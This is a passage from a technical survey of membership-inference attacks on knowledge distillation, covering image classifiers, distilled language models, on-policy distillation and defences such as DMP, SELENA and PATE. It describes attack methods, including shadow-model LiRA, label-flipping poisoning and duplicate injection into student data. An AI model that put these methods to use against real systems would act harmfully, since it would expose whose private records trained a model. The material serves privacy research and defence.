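With both changes, the attack found only 0.1% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.01%, though this is ten times as many as guessing would find. Its accuracy varied widely between records. With 4,000 shadow models, the attack was about as accurate on some records as a direct attack on the teacher, and on the hospital data these included the records that the teacher exposed most.

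### Why the student can be easier to attack than the answers

The attacks on students did better than the attack on the teacher's answers. This is consistent with the post-processing rule, which limits only the best possible attack. Anyone who holds the answers can train a student on them and run End-to-End LiRA on it, so the best attack on the answers is at least as good as the best attack on the student. The indirect attack is a weaker method that takes one number from each of a few answers and combines these numbers with a formula that ignores how they are related.

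Training a student combines the teacher's answers better than the indirect attack does, because it fits one function to all of them, including thousands of hints too weak for that attack to use. The attacker can then query this function on the record itself. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) points out that when an attacker can see only a model's outputs, adding a record to the training data changes the output most on that record. The teacher's answers don't include an output for the record, but the student provides an estimate of one.

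Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to express the difference. Let $Y$ be the membership of a record, $X$ what the attacker observes, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of prediction methods that the attacker is able to use. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

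where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without seeing $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information, which processing can never increase. If $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, processing can increase it.

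Their example is an encrypted message. In principle, the encrypted text contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decryption makes the message readable without adding information. Training a student similarly helps an attacker whose other methods can't make full use of the teacher's answers.

### Duplicates, poisoned records and unfamiliar student data

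If the student set contains a near-copy of a teacher record, the teacher's answer on the copy is almost the same as its answer on the record itself. To measure the effect, Jagielski and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 duplicates back and attacked the teacher records that had a duplicate in the student set. Both the indirect attack and the attack on students became more successful, and the indirect attack's improvement was far too large to be due to chance. Removing the duplicates therefore improved privacy, and it also raised the students' accuracy slightly, from about 87.5% to 88%.

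An attacker may also be able to poison the teacher set by adding copies of the target record with a wrong label, which is called label flipping. The teacher tends to learn the wrong label unless the genuine record is also in the set, in which case the correct label competes with it. The teacher's output therefore depends much more on whether the genuine record was there. On CIFAR-10, poisoning made many records more exposed through the teacher, and their exposure through the teacher's answers rose too. The relationship between these two risks was the same for poisoned records as for the others, so distillation neither blocked the poisoning nor made it worse.

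That attack was aimed at the teacher. Jagielski and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could poison the data in a way that increases the student's leakage without making the teacher look riskier. The result on duplicates suggests that an attacker could try adding copies of the target record to the student set. A developer who gathers student data from the open web can't easily rule this out.

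A student set that is very different from the teacher set can increase leakage, even though duplicates also increase it. Jagielski and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher using CIFAR-100 images. The two datasets share no classes, so the teacher had to sort pictures of unfamiliar things into its own ten classes. The students leaked more than students trained on CIFAR-10 images, and they were less accurate, at about 85% instead of 88%.

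Jagielski and colleagues trace this to entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. When the teacher puts almost all the probability on one class, the small remainder has little influence on the student. On an unfamiliar image, the teacher spreads the probability more evenly, and the way it is divided can reflect particular training records. Its predictions had a mean entropy of 0.24 on CIFAR-10 images. Even when the researchers chose the CIFAR-100 images with the lowest entropy, the mean was 0.39 and the students leaked more. Choosing images with higher entropy increased the leakage further.

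### The effect of temperature

Raising the temperature also spreads the teacher's answers more evenly across the classes. Using End-to-End LiRA on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues identified about four times as many members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the temperature was 4 as when it was 0.1. The students' accuracy stayed at roughly 88%. At a low temperature the answers are close to class labels, so the student learns little from the teacher's ratings of the other classes, which contain some of the information about membership.

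Temperature makes no difference to an attacker who sees the teacher's answers, because the scaling is easy to undo. Raw outputs of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 4. The logarithm of 51/31 is about 0.5, and multiplying by 4 gives 2, the difference between the first two raw outputs. An attacker who has only the student can't undo the teacher's scaling this way, and rescaling the student's outputs doesn't help because LiRA gives the same result at any scale. A better attack might still recover what a low temperature hides, so the fourfold reduction is not guaranteed.

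Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019), in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, proposed distillation as a defence and recommended a higher temperature for more privacy, at some cost in accuracy. *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (2021) repeats the advice. The original evidence comes from AlexNet students on CIFAR-100:

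| Temperature | Student's accuracy on the teacher set | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.6% | 37.3% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 35.7% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 32.8% | 52.5% |
| 8 | 12.1% | 12.3% | 51.7% |

Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the leakage fell because the students lost accuracy, which the students in their own experiments did not. The table supports this only in part. Test accuracy collapsed between temperatures of 6 and 8, but most of the fall in attack accuracy came earlier. Between 2 and 6, test accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, while the students' accuracy on the teacher's records fell by 10.2 points, so they were already copying the teacher less faithfully where it had memorised most. High temperature may have protected those records by making distillation work badly.

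The two studies also measured different things. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported average attack accuracy, which can fall even if the most exposed records remain easy to identify. Their other results fit the later findings better. They found more leakage when the teacher's answers on the student's training records had higher entropy, as Jagielski and colleagues did with CIFAR-100 images.

Behrens and Zdeborová provide independent evidence that higher temperatures transfer more of what a teacher has memorised. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They stopped training some teachers after these had memorised their training sums but before they had learned the general rule. They then trained students on part of each teacher's training set. At a temperature of 10, the students solved the rest of that set more often than sums new to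 the teacher, and with enough data they solved all of it. At a temperature of 0.1, students performed the same whichever teacher had supplied the answers.

The trend can't continue forever, because at an infinite temperature every class gets the same probability and the answers contain no information. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's students, trained at a temperature of 8, may have been closer to this extreme than one would expect from the temperature alone, because how much a student can learn from very flat answers also depends on how it is trained.

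In the pruning studies, leakage and task accuracy often rose together, but in Jagielski and colleagues' distillation experiments, leakage rose while accuracy fell or stayed the same. A developer therefore can't judge a student's leakage from its test accuracy.

### When the student set is private

A hospital might use a large public model to label its own patients' records, then train a small model on the labeled records and publish it. Because the student trains directly on the private records, distillation does not separate those records from the published model. The attacker's only obstacle is that they may not know the exact labels the teacher produced.

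Jagielski and colleagues therefore varied what the attacker knows about the teacher. In the easiest case, the attacker has the exact teacher and can compute the label the student would have trained on for any record. In an intermediate case, the attacker knows only that the teacher is one of a few candidates, as might happen if the developer picked from a handful of popular public models. In the hardest case, the attacker collects similar data and trains a surrogate teacher to label the shadow students' data.

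On CIFAR-10, the attack was less successful when the attacker knew less. But even with only a surrogate teacher, the attacker could identify up to 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times as many as by guessing.

An attack can expose some members even when its average accuracy is close to 50%. For example, one that finds 1% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members is 50.45% accurate. The leakage that Jagielski and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the earlier results of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, whose attacks on the student set were only 50.5% to 53.9% accurate. They had concluded from these results that distillation poses no membership risk to the student set, and argued that the teacher's noisy labels contain nothing sensitive about its records. Even if the labels contain nothing sensitive, an unusually close fit to the teacher's answer for a record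 can reveal that the student trained on it.

### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, the student trains directly on the teacher's own training records, so there is little reason to expect distillation to protect them.

Developers often mix the teacher's answers with the true labels. The student's loss is then

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_Q + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_S,$$

where $\ell_Q$ measures how far the student is from the teacher's answers and $\ell_S$ how far it is from the true labels. With $\alpha = 0$ the teacher plays no part and this is ordinary training. With $\alpha = 1$ the student trains only on the teacher's answers.

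Jagielski and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 students at $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Leakage seemed to rise slightly as the student relied more on the teacher. They suggest that the teacher has already memorised some of the records and that a second round of training reinforces this. Retraining a pruned network also uses the private records a second time, but the effect in these distillation experiments was small. Self-distillation therefore leaks at least about as much as ordinary training, and a developer who uses it to compress a model shouldn't count it as a privacy measure.

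### Small models and well-informed attackers

Most of this evidence comes from very small models. The CIFAR-10 network trains in under 15 seconds, and the networks for purchases and hospital records have a single hidden layer. Results for larger language models are mixed. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students still reveal which examples were in their teachers' training data, whereas *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that students inherited only 2% of what their teacher had memorised.

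The experiments had to use small models because the attacks require training so many. The CIFAR-10 experiments used almost 30,000 models, which took less than a week to train on one graphics processor. If a teacher and a student each took a day to train, End-to-End LiRA with 100 shadow models would take 200 days on the same processor, and the indirect attack with 4,000 shadow teachers would take 11 years. The indirect attack begins to beat guessing with about 100 shadow teachers, but Jagielski and colleagues present it as an explanation of how distillation leaks information rather than as a practical threat.

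Attacks that need fewer shadow models may reduce the computation required. RMIA, an attack by Zarifzadeh and colleagues, finds two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates when the attacker can train only one or two shadow models. An attacker who adapted RMIA to distillation would still have to train a teacher and a student for each shadow model, but might need only a few pairs.

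These versions of LiRA also require the attacker to choose the target records before training any shadow models. For End-to-End LiRA, the attacker must also know the student set. Jagielski and colleagues made these strong assumptions deliberately, to measure the worst case after earlier studies had tested distillation against weaker attackers.

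## Leakage in distilled language models

A student language model can learn from much more detailed labels than a student classifier can. It predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the teacher can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A 256-token document can therefore come with 255 lists of tens of thousands of probabilities each, whereas a CIFAR-10 image comes with one list of ten.

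A student trained on soft labels learns to match the teacher's full output distributions. With hard labels, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as ordinary data. Hard labels are the only option if the teacher is a commercial service that returns nothing but text.

Training on soft labels also requires choosing a divergence. Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution for the next token and $q$ the student's. Forward KL, $KL(p\|q)$, heavily penalises a student that gives little probability to a token the teacher finds likely. Reverse KL, $KL(q\|p)$, heavily penalises a student that favours tokens the teacher finds unlikely. If the teacher gives two words 49.5% each and a third 1%, while the student gives them 98%, 1% and 1%, forward KL is 1.59 and reverse KL is only 0.63. A small student can therefore do fairly well under reverse KL by copying part of the teacher's distribution.

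Developers often fine-tune the teacher on private text and then distil it on the same text, so the student trains on the private records directly.

### Detecting a record and reproducing its text

Many studies of distilled language models measure memorisation instead of membership. Most of them define a training text as memorised if the model can reproduce it. To test this, researchers give the model the beginning of the text, take its most probable token at every step, and check whether the continuation matches the original exactly.

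A model can fail this test and still reveal membership. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct token from 20% to 30% at each of 50 positions, but another token always has 40%. The model never reproduces the text, yet the probability it assigns to the whole passage is about 600 million times higher than before. A model can also pass the test on a passage it never trained on, if the passage is predictable.

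### Teacher records outside the student set

*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* tests whether students reveal records that only their teachers trained on. The researchers split 11,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of instructions and responses, evenly between teacher and student. They used teachers from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families and compared six methods:

| Method | Text the student trains on | Divergence |
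|---|---|---|
| KD | Student set | Forward KL |
| SeqKD | Teacher's responses | Forward KL |
| ImitKD | Student's own responses | Forward KL |
| GKD | Student set | Jensen–Shannon |
| MiniLLM | Student set and student's own responses | Reverse KL |
| DistiLLM | The same, in changing proportions | Reverse KL, with the student's distribution blended into the teacher's |

They ran seven attacks. The two strongest compared the student's loss on a record with the loss of another model that had not been fine-tuned on that record. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.98 on the GPT-2 and OPT teachers and 0.93 on the LLaMA-2 teacher. On OPT students with 1.3 billion weights, the best attack's AUC ranged from 0.64 for GKD to 0.83 for ImitKD.

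For the larger GPT-2 students, the average AUC of one strong attack was 69% of its AUC on the teacher. This ratio overstates the students' relative leakage because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the students had about 37% of the teacher's leakage. The drop was much steeper at a false positive rate of 1%. The seven attacks found on average 18% of members when attacking the GPT-2 teacher and 37% when attacking the OPT teacher, but less than 2% when attacking the students of either. None of these attacks repeated the whole distillation pipeline, as End-to-End LiRA does, so an attacker able to do that might find more members.

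Leakage depended on the distillation method. When the researchers changed only the divergence, forward KL gave the highest attack AUC and reverse KL the lowest. Training on more of the student's own responses raised the AUC of one attack on an OPT student from 0.76 to 0.83. SeqKD leaked the most at low false positive rates, probably because a teacher that has memorised private text can reproduce it in the student's training responses. Smaller students leaked less but also performed worse.

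The order of the tasks by membership AUC was nearly the reverse of their order by memorisation. Membership AUC was close to 0.90 for creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, and below 0.60 for classification, summarisation and questions about a supplied passage. The student models reproduced the most text in classification and in questions about a passage. This is probably because the prompt largely determines the answers to these tasks, so a model can produce the right words without having memorised them.

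The same problem affects the study's main memorisation result. The researchers counted how many of 32 tokens each model reproduced, and the student and teacher had the same count for 11.35% of samples. That count could be small, and a match doesn't show that the student learned those tokens from the teacher. Showing that would require a comparison with a similar model trained without the teacher.

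### Students trained only on generated text

Hard labels can carry private information even when the teacher's text does not quote any private record. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron. They added 3,000 artificial records to the training data, usually repeating each one ten times. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100,000 emails from one general prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on those emails. They built this second model as an attack tool, but it is in effect a student trained on hard labels.

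The second model revealed which artificial records the first had trained on. Given the first 50 tokens of a record, it also completed the next ten correctly or nearly correctly more often for those records than for similar held-out records. It leaked much less than the first model. The study's pseudocode lists the artificial records as an input to the second round of training, which would invalidate the result. But the text describes training only on the generated emails, and the large drop in leakage fits that description. The repeated records made up 6.4% of the first model's training data, so an ordinary email that appears once would be less exposed.

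An attacker can also work from the generated text without training a large model. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, counted short word sequences in the text and used the counts to estimate how likely each candidate record was. This attack had an AUC of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news articles. An artificial record had to appear eight times as often in the training data for an attack on the text to work as well as an attack on the model. Very unusual records left few traces, because the model rarely wrote anything like them.

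Mitchell and colleagues' attack was far stronger than a similar word-counting attack. It worked best on some of the strangest records, though not on strings of random tokens. As with image classifiers, training a student model seems to combine many weak signals that simpler attacks miss.

A student's training data is easier to detect than its teacher's. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) tested students trained only on a teacher's written reasoning. Its attack uses reinforcement learning to make the student reconstruct candidate texts. It detected which texts the student had trained on with an AUC of 0.97 when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and 0.87 when it was Gemini 2.0 Flash. This could help a company show that someone had trained on its model's output, but it doesn't reveal the teacher's own training data.

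### The same private data for teacher and student

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* compares three models trained on the same million web passages: a large teacher, a small student that learned from the teacher's soft labels, and a model of the student's size trained by ordinary fine-tuning. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

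| Model family | Distilled student | Ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |

Distillation cut memorisation by 58% to 78% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the student models predicted new text better. Of the 706 passages that the Pythia students memorised across three runs, 676 were "easy" passages that both the teacher and the ordinarily fine-tuned model had memorised. These tended to be repetitive enough to compress well. A classifier using only compressibility and the teacher's perplexity could identify nearly all the passages that the student would memorise, so a developer could remove them before distillation.

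The students reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not, or 0.9%, which is lower than the 2% in the study's summary. Passages memorised by the teacher but not by the ordinary model made up 13% of the OLMo-2 student's memorised text and 27% of the Qwen-3 student's, compared with under 3% for Pythia.

The researchers attribute the reduction to soft labels. Ordinary training pushes the model towards the exact next token, however unlikely it is, while a student that can't match its teacher's confidence can learn a flatter distribution. This explanation is incomplete, because the teacher was very confident about the memorised passages, so its soft labels must have put nearly all their probability on the true tokens.

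They also tested hard labels by giving the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and having it generate the rest. The resulting student memorised 0.07% of passages, the same as with soft labels, but it inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 under soft labels. The student's training data still included the real beginning of every private passage, and wherever the teacher had memorised the rest, it reproduced that text as well.

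In *From Teacher to Student*, Singh (2025) ran a smaller test on GPT-2, again using the same data for teacher and student. The table shows the share of Dolly responses that each model reproduced exactly. The teacher, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced 65.4%.

| Student's weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | Soft labels, forward KL | Hard labels | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
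| 340 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

Distillation reduced memorisation in every case, but with forward KL the largest student's rate fell by only a tenth. Reverse KL reduced it most, which agrees with the membership results. However, Singh's reverse-KL method also changed other parts of the training. Memorisation rates here are far higher than for web passages, so the size of the reduction may differ between the two kinds of data.

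### How far the results conflict

The membership study concludes that distillation fails to protect private data, while the two memorisation studies recommend it for privacy. Much of this disagreement comes from their different baselines. The membership study tests for any leakage beyond random guessing, whereas the memorisation studies compare the student with a model fine-tuned directly on the private data and treat any reduction as a benefit of distillation. A student could easily leak less than the fine-tuned model and still reveal many members.

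The findings on temperature conflict more directly. Raising it reduced the amount of text that language-model students reproduced, whereas Jagielski and colleagues found that it increased membership leakage in image classifiers. Both effects could occur in one model, because flatter labels make a student less certain of the exact next token but give it more information about how the teacher rates the alternatives. None of these studies measured both effects on the same students.

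There is fairly good evidence that distillation reduces verbatim copying compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same private text. Membership leakage may not fall by a similar amount, and in the image experiments on self-distillation it did not fall at all.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers during training and the teacher supplies a probability distribution for each token. The teacher's input often includes a reference answer that the student's doesn't, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. The student never trains on the text of that answer, so an attacker may learn very little from the student's loss on it.

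Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, showed that the student can still expose the record. Their attacker knows the prompt and reference answer, and trains eight reference models in the same way as the target but without the records under test. The attacker has the target write several answers and, for each token $y_t$, computes

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{target}}(y_t) - \max_k \log p_k(y_t),$$

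where $p_k$ is the probability under reference model $k$. A positive value means that the target favours the token more than any of the reference models does. The attack averages these values over all tokens, giving negative ones much less weight. In one experiment on maths problems, only 7% of tokens had positive values, but about 83% of the tokens with the largest values came from members.

Across 15 students trained on maths, medical questions or programming, the attack's average AUC was 0.875, and it found 21% to 74% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The loss on the reference answer gave AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.56. When the researchers applied older attacks to the same student-generated answers, the best of them averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from examining what the student generates. A version that used the student's text without probabilities reached AUCs of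 0.66 to 0.85.

Leakage appears weaker when the model acts as its own teacher, with the reference answer added to its prompt. Li and Wang (2026), in *OP-Print*, found that standard attacks performed close to chance on such models, and their own attack reached AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.61. They trained no reference models, so their test was less demanding. But Lu and colleagues, who used reference models, also found less leakage from a self-taught student than from one with an external teacher.

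Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Alignment*, tried to identify the prompts used in on-policy distillation. Their main signal is how much closer the student moved to the teacher on a given prompt. Combined with several other signals, it gave AUCs of 0.79 to 0.94 on maths problems. The attack worked best when training on one prompt did little to improve the student on others, and was close to chance when the improvement carried over strongly to prompts outside the training set. The method needs the student from before and after distillation, the teacher or a similar model, and a set of known members. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that someone who can only query the finished student has much less access than this.

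Lu and colleagues also tested two ways of reducing leakage on a student with 1.7 billion weights. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, lowered the AUC from 0.85–0.97 to 0.65–0.79. Adding differentially private training with an epsilon of about 8 lowered it to roughly 0.5. This protection removed most of the benefit of distillation. The gain in maths accuracy fell from 5 points to 1.7, and the gain on medical questions fell from 4 points to almost nothing.

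## Distillation schemes designed to protect training data

Ordinary distillation is meant to produce a smaller or more accurate model, and any protection for the training data is a side effect. Several researchers have changed the procedure to make privacy the main purpose.

### Distillation for membership privacy

The scheme that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call distillation for membership privacy (DMP) has three steps:

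1. Train a teacher on the private records without any protection.
2. Collect separate, unlabelled reference records and keep those on which the teacher's answers have low entropy.
3. Train a student on the reference records with the teacher's answers as labels, and release only the student.

Plain distillation lacks the selection in step 2. The student also has the same architecture as the teacher, because DMP isn't meant to compress the model.

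An ideal reference record is one that the teacher would have answered in the same way if a given private record had been missing from its training set. Let $f_T$ be the teacher, $f_T'$ a teacher trained without that private record, and $f_S$ the student. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr look for a reference set $X$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X} \Big|\,KL\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big) - KL\big(f_T'(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big)\Big|.$$

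Computing this would mean retraining the teacher without each private record in turn, so they use entropy as a substitute. An answer of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.11, and one of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of 1.03. The teacher tends to give low-entropy answers to easy records, and no single training record affects those answers much. The derivation relies on several approximations, so entropy helps to choose the data but doesn't guarantee privacy.

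On the purchase data, students trained on higher-entropy answers were more accurate but also leaked more, so selecting lower-entropy answers gives up some accuracy for privacy.

The table compares undefended models with DMP students under a white-box attack by someone who already knows half the members.

| Dataset and network | Attack accuracy, undefended → DMP | Test accuracy, undefended → DMP |
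|---|---|---|
| Purchases, fully connected | 77.1% → 55.3% | 76.0% → 74.1% |
| Texas hospital records, fully connected | 84.0% → 55.3% | 48.7% → 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 90.3% → 55.7% | 36.8% → 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-19 | 82.3% → 54.7% | 65.5% → 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 77.9% → 51.3% | 67.5% → 65.0% |

The CIFAR datasets were too small to allow any selection, so the students trained on all the remaining images. The CIFAR results are therefore for plain distillation with a separate student set. Jagielski and colleagues later showed that this approach leaves some records almost as exposed as before.

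DMP needs reference data from the same distribution as the private records. This data can also be private, such as a bank's unlabelled records. For cases without reference data, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained an image generator on the private CIFAR-10 images and used its output instead. With 37,500 synthetic images, attack accuracy was 52.1%, but test accuracy fell to 57.5%. Training the generator also uses the private data again, so the post-processing rule no longer applies to step 3. Hu and colleagues describe two later variants that need no public data because they take all the student's records from the private training set.

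### Repeated distillation with masked confidences

DMP gives a developer few ways to choose how much accuracy to give up for privacy. *Repeated Knowledge Distillation with Confidence Masking to Mitigate Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) presents RepKD, a tool that lets the developer set the number of distillation rounds and the strength of the masking. In each round, a teacher labels a surrogate dataset, RepKD masks the teacher's confidences by perturbing them, and a student trains on the masked labels. That student becomes the teacher for the next round.

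A mask that rounded to the nearest 10% would hide the red parrot's effect on the teacher's answer for the red car, because probabilities of 1% and 2% would both become zero. It would not hide a larger effect, such as a mislabelled record changing the teacher's top class for a similar image.

If the surrogate data are separate from the private records, the post-processing rule covers every round. More rounds then can't help the best possible attacker, but the rule doesn't determine how much they hurt the attacker. In tests on several models and datasets, RepKD made a black-box attack completely ineffective and greatly reduced the accuracy of a white-box attack, while test accuracy fell by only 0.6%. This held even when the surrogate data differed from the private data, a less demanding assumption than DMP's.

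### SELENA

SELENA, which Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, needs no data beyond the private training set. It works as follows:

1. For each record, choose at random 10 of 25 sub-models that will not train on it.
2. Train the sub-models. Each one sees about 60% of the records.
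3. Label each record with the average answer of the 10 sub-models that did not train on it.
4. Train a student on all the records with these labels, and release only the student.

The student learns to respond to each training record as a model would respond to a record it had not been trained on. Releasing the ensemble itself would be less safe. An attacker could add a little noise to a training record, and the ensemble would process it as a new record and might use sub-models trained on the original. Repeated queries would also expose members, because the ensemble always uses the same 10 sub-models for a member but keeps changing its selection for a non-member.

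Tang and colleagues ran several black-box attacks, including some in which the attacker used known members to build a copy of the ensemble and estimate the student's training labels. The table gives the most accurate attack in each case.

| Dataset | Attack accuracy, undefended → SELENA | Test accuracy, undefended → SELENA |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 67.3% → 54.3% | 83.2% → 79.3% |
| Texas hospital records | 66.0% → 55.1% | 52.3% → 52.6% |
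| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% → 58.3% | 77.0% → 74.6% |

Early stopping provides some of this benefit with less computation. When the researchers stopped ordinary training on CIFAR-100 at SELENA's test accuracy, the attack was 63.6% accurate, about 5 points higher than against SELENA. SELENA took 29.6 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 1.8 hours for an undefended network. In *SEDMA*, Nakai, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose another self-distillation method, intended to reduce the computation needed by schemes that split the training data.

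SELENA comes with a limited proof. An attacker who queries the ensemble once, on the record in question, can do no better than guess, because the answer always comes from 10 sub-models that were not trained on that record, even if it is a member. For the student, attack accuracy is at most $50\% + \alpha + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of records for which distillation changes the distribution of answers by more than $\alpha$. Tang and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small.

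The proof doesn't cover attacks that combine queries on several records. Tang and colleagues point out that it can't be extended to every dataset, because two nearly identical records with different labels could reveal each other. They argue that such pairs are rare in practice. On CIFAR-100, only 6 of 50,000 training images had a differently labelled test image within the smallest distance they checked.

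### PATE

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, designed a scheme with a much broader guarantee. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) divides the private records among many teachers so that each record goes to exactly one. The teachers then vote on the class of a public, unlabelled record $x$. If $n_j(x)$ teachers choose class $j$, PATE releases the label

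$$\arg\max_j \left\{ n_j(x) + \text{Lap}(1/\gamma) \right\},$$

where $\text{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is a fresh draw of random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\gamma$. A student trains on the public data, using these labels for some of the records. The developer releases the student and keeps the teachers and vote counts private.

Suppose 250 teacher models at a hospital vote on whether a public scan shows a disease, and only teacher 17 was trained on a particular patient's record. If the hospital removes that record and retrains every teacher with the same random choices, the other 249 teachers will be identical and vote as before. Only teacher 17's vote can change, which would lower one count by one and raise the other by one. The table shows the effect with noise of scale 20, the level used in the experiments.

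| Patient's record | Votes for "disease" | Votes for "healthy" | Chance of releasing "disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 130 | 120 | 62.1% |
| Removed | 129 | 121 | 59.8% |

Someone who sees the label "disease" therefore learns very little about whether the patient's record was in the training data. If the vote were 220 to 30, the chance of that label would be 99.98% with or without the record.

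Each label the student receives from the teachers satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of $2\gamma$, or 0.1 when $\gamma$ is 0.05. (Papernot and colleagues also give a figure of 0.05, which doesn't match their theorem.) *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) explains that the student gets only a fixed number of labels because the privacy loss grows with each one. For 1,000 labels, a general theorem gives a total epsilon of about 26. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 8.19 by accounting for how little a label reveals when most teachers agree.

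On handwritten digits, a student with 100 labels reached 98.0% accuracy with an epsilon of 2.04, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy. On house numbers, a student with 1,000 labels reached 90.7% with an epsilon of 8.19, compared with 92.8% without privacy. Using 500 labels lowered epsilon to 5.04 and accuracy to 82.7%. These epsilons depend on the private votes, so publishing them safely would require adding noise, which the reported figures do not include.

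At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an epsilon of 2.04 limits any attack to finding about 0.8% of members, even if the attacker has the student's weights. An epsilon of 8.19 gives no useful limit. The guarantee doesn't protect the records the student trains on, so those have to be public.

Papernot and colleagues did not report attack accuracy, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked PATE students on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing. However, the best reported PATE student, with five teachers and an epsilon of 11,684, reached 68.1% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for DMP. Splitting 25,000 images among many teachers leaves each with too little data, whereas DMP trains one teacher on all of them.

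A developer who wants a small private model but has no public data can train both the teacher and the student with DP-SGD. Both stages use the private records, so they must split one privacy budget, much as Mireshghallah and colleagues split theirs among rounds of pruning.

### Tests on the most vulnerable records

Most of the evidence for DMP and SELENA is average attack accuracy. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argue that even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate can be low despite serious leakage when it is calculated over a whole dataset. They imagine a "defence" that reveals only whether one particular person's record is in the training set. With 50,000 records, it would raise the true positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, although that person would have no privacy.

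Real networks show a milder version of this. An experiment with 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models measured the risk to each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected the most vulnerable image's membership 99.9% of the time, compared with about 4% for the dataset as a whole.

Repeating this for every defence would take too many models, so they used canaries, which are records made to resemble the most vulnerable ones. They added 500 canaries to CIFAR-10, each in a random half of 64 training sets, and measured the attack only on the canaries. Two of the five defences they tested, SELENA and data-free distillation, use distillation. In data-free distillation, a generator makes synthetic images that match statistics stored in the teacher, and the student trains on the teacher's outputs for those images.

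For data-free distillation, the canaries were images with random wrong labels. SELENA needed a different kind of canary because its labels come from sub-models that did not train on the record. For example, the training set might contain a bird mislabelled "aeroplane" and a nearly identical bird with the correct label. SELENA labels the correctly labelled image using 10 sub-models that did not train on it, but on average six of them trained on the mislabelled one. Those six tend to predict "aeroplane". The student learns this label for the correctly labelled image and predicts it for the mislabelled one too.

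With mislabelled images alone, the attack on SELENA found 13.8% of members. Adding correctly labelled duplicates raised this to 52.7%, which was close to half because each duplicate was in the training set only half the time. When the duplicates were always present and had the same wrong labels, the attack found 99.7%. These results are consistent with Tang and colleagues' theorem. Querying the ensemble directly on the mislabelled images did no better than guessing, but querying it on their nearest neighbours revealed membership.

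The table compares the two distillation defences with an undefended network and three versions of DP-SGD. The middle columns give the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Ordinary records | Canaries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
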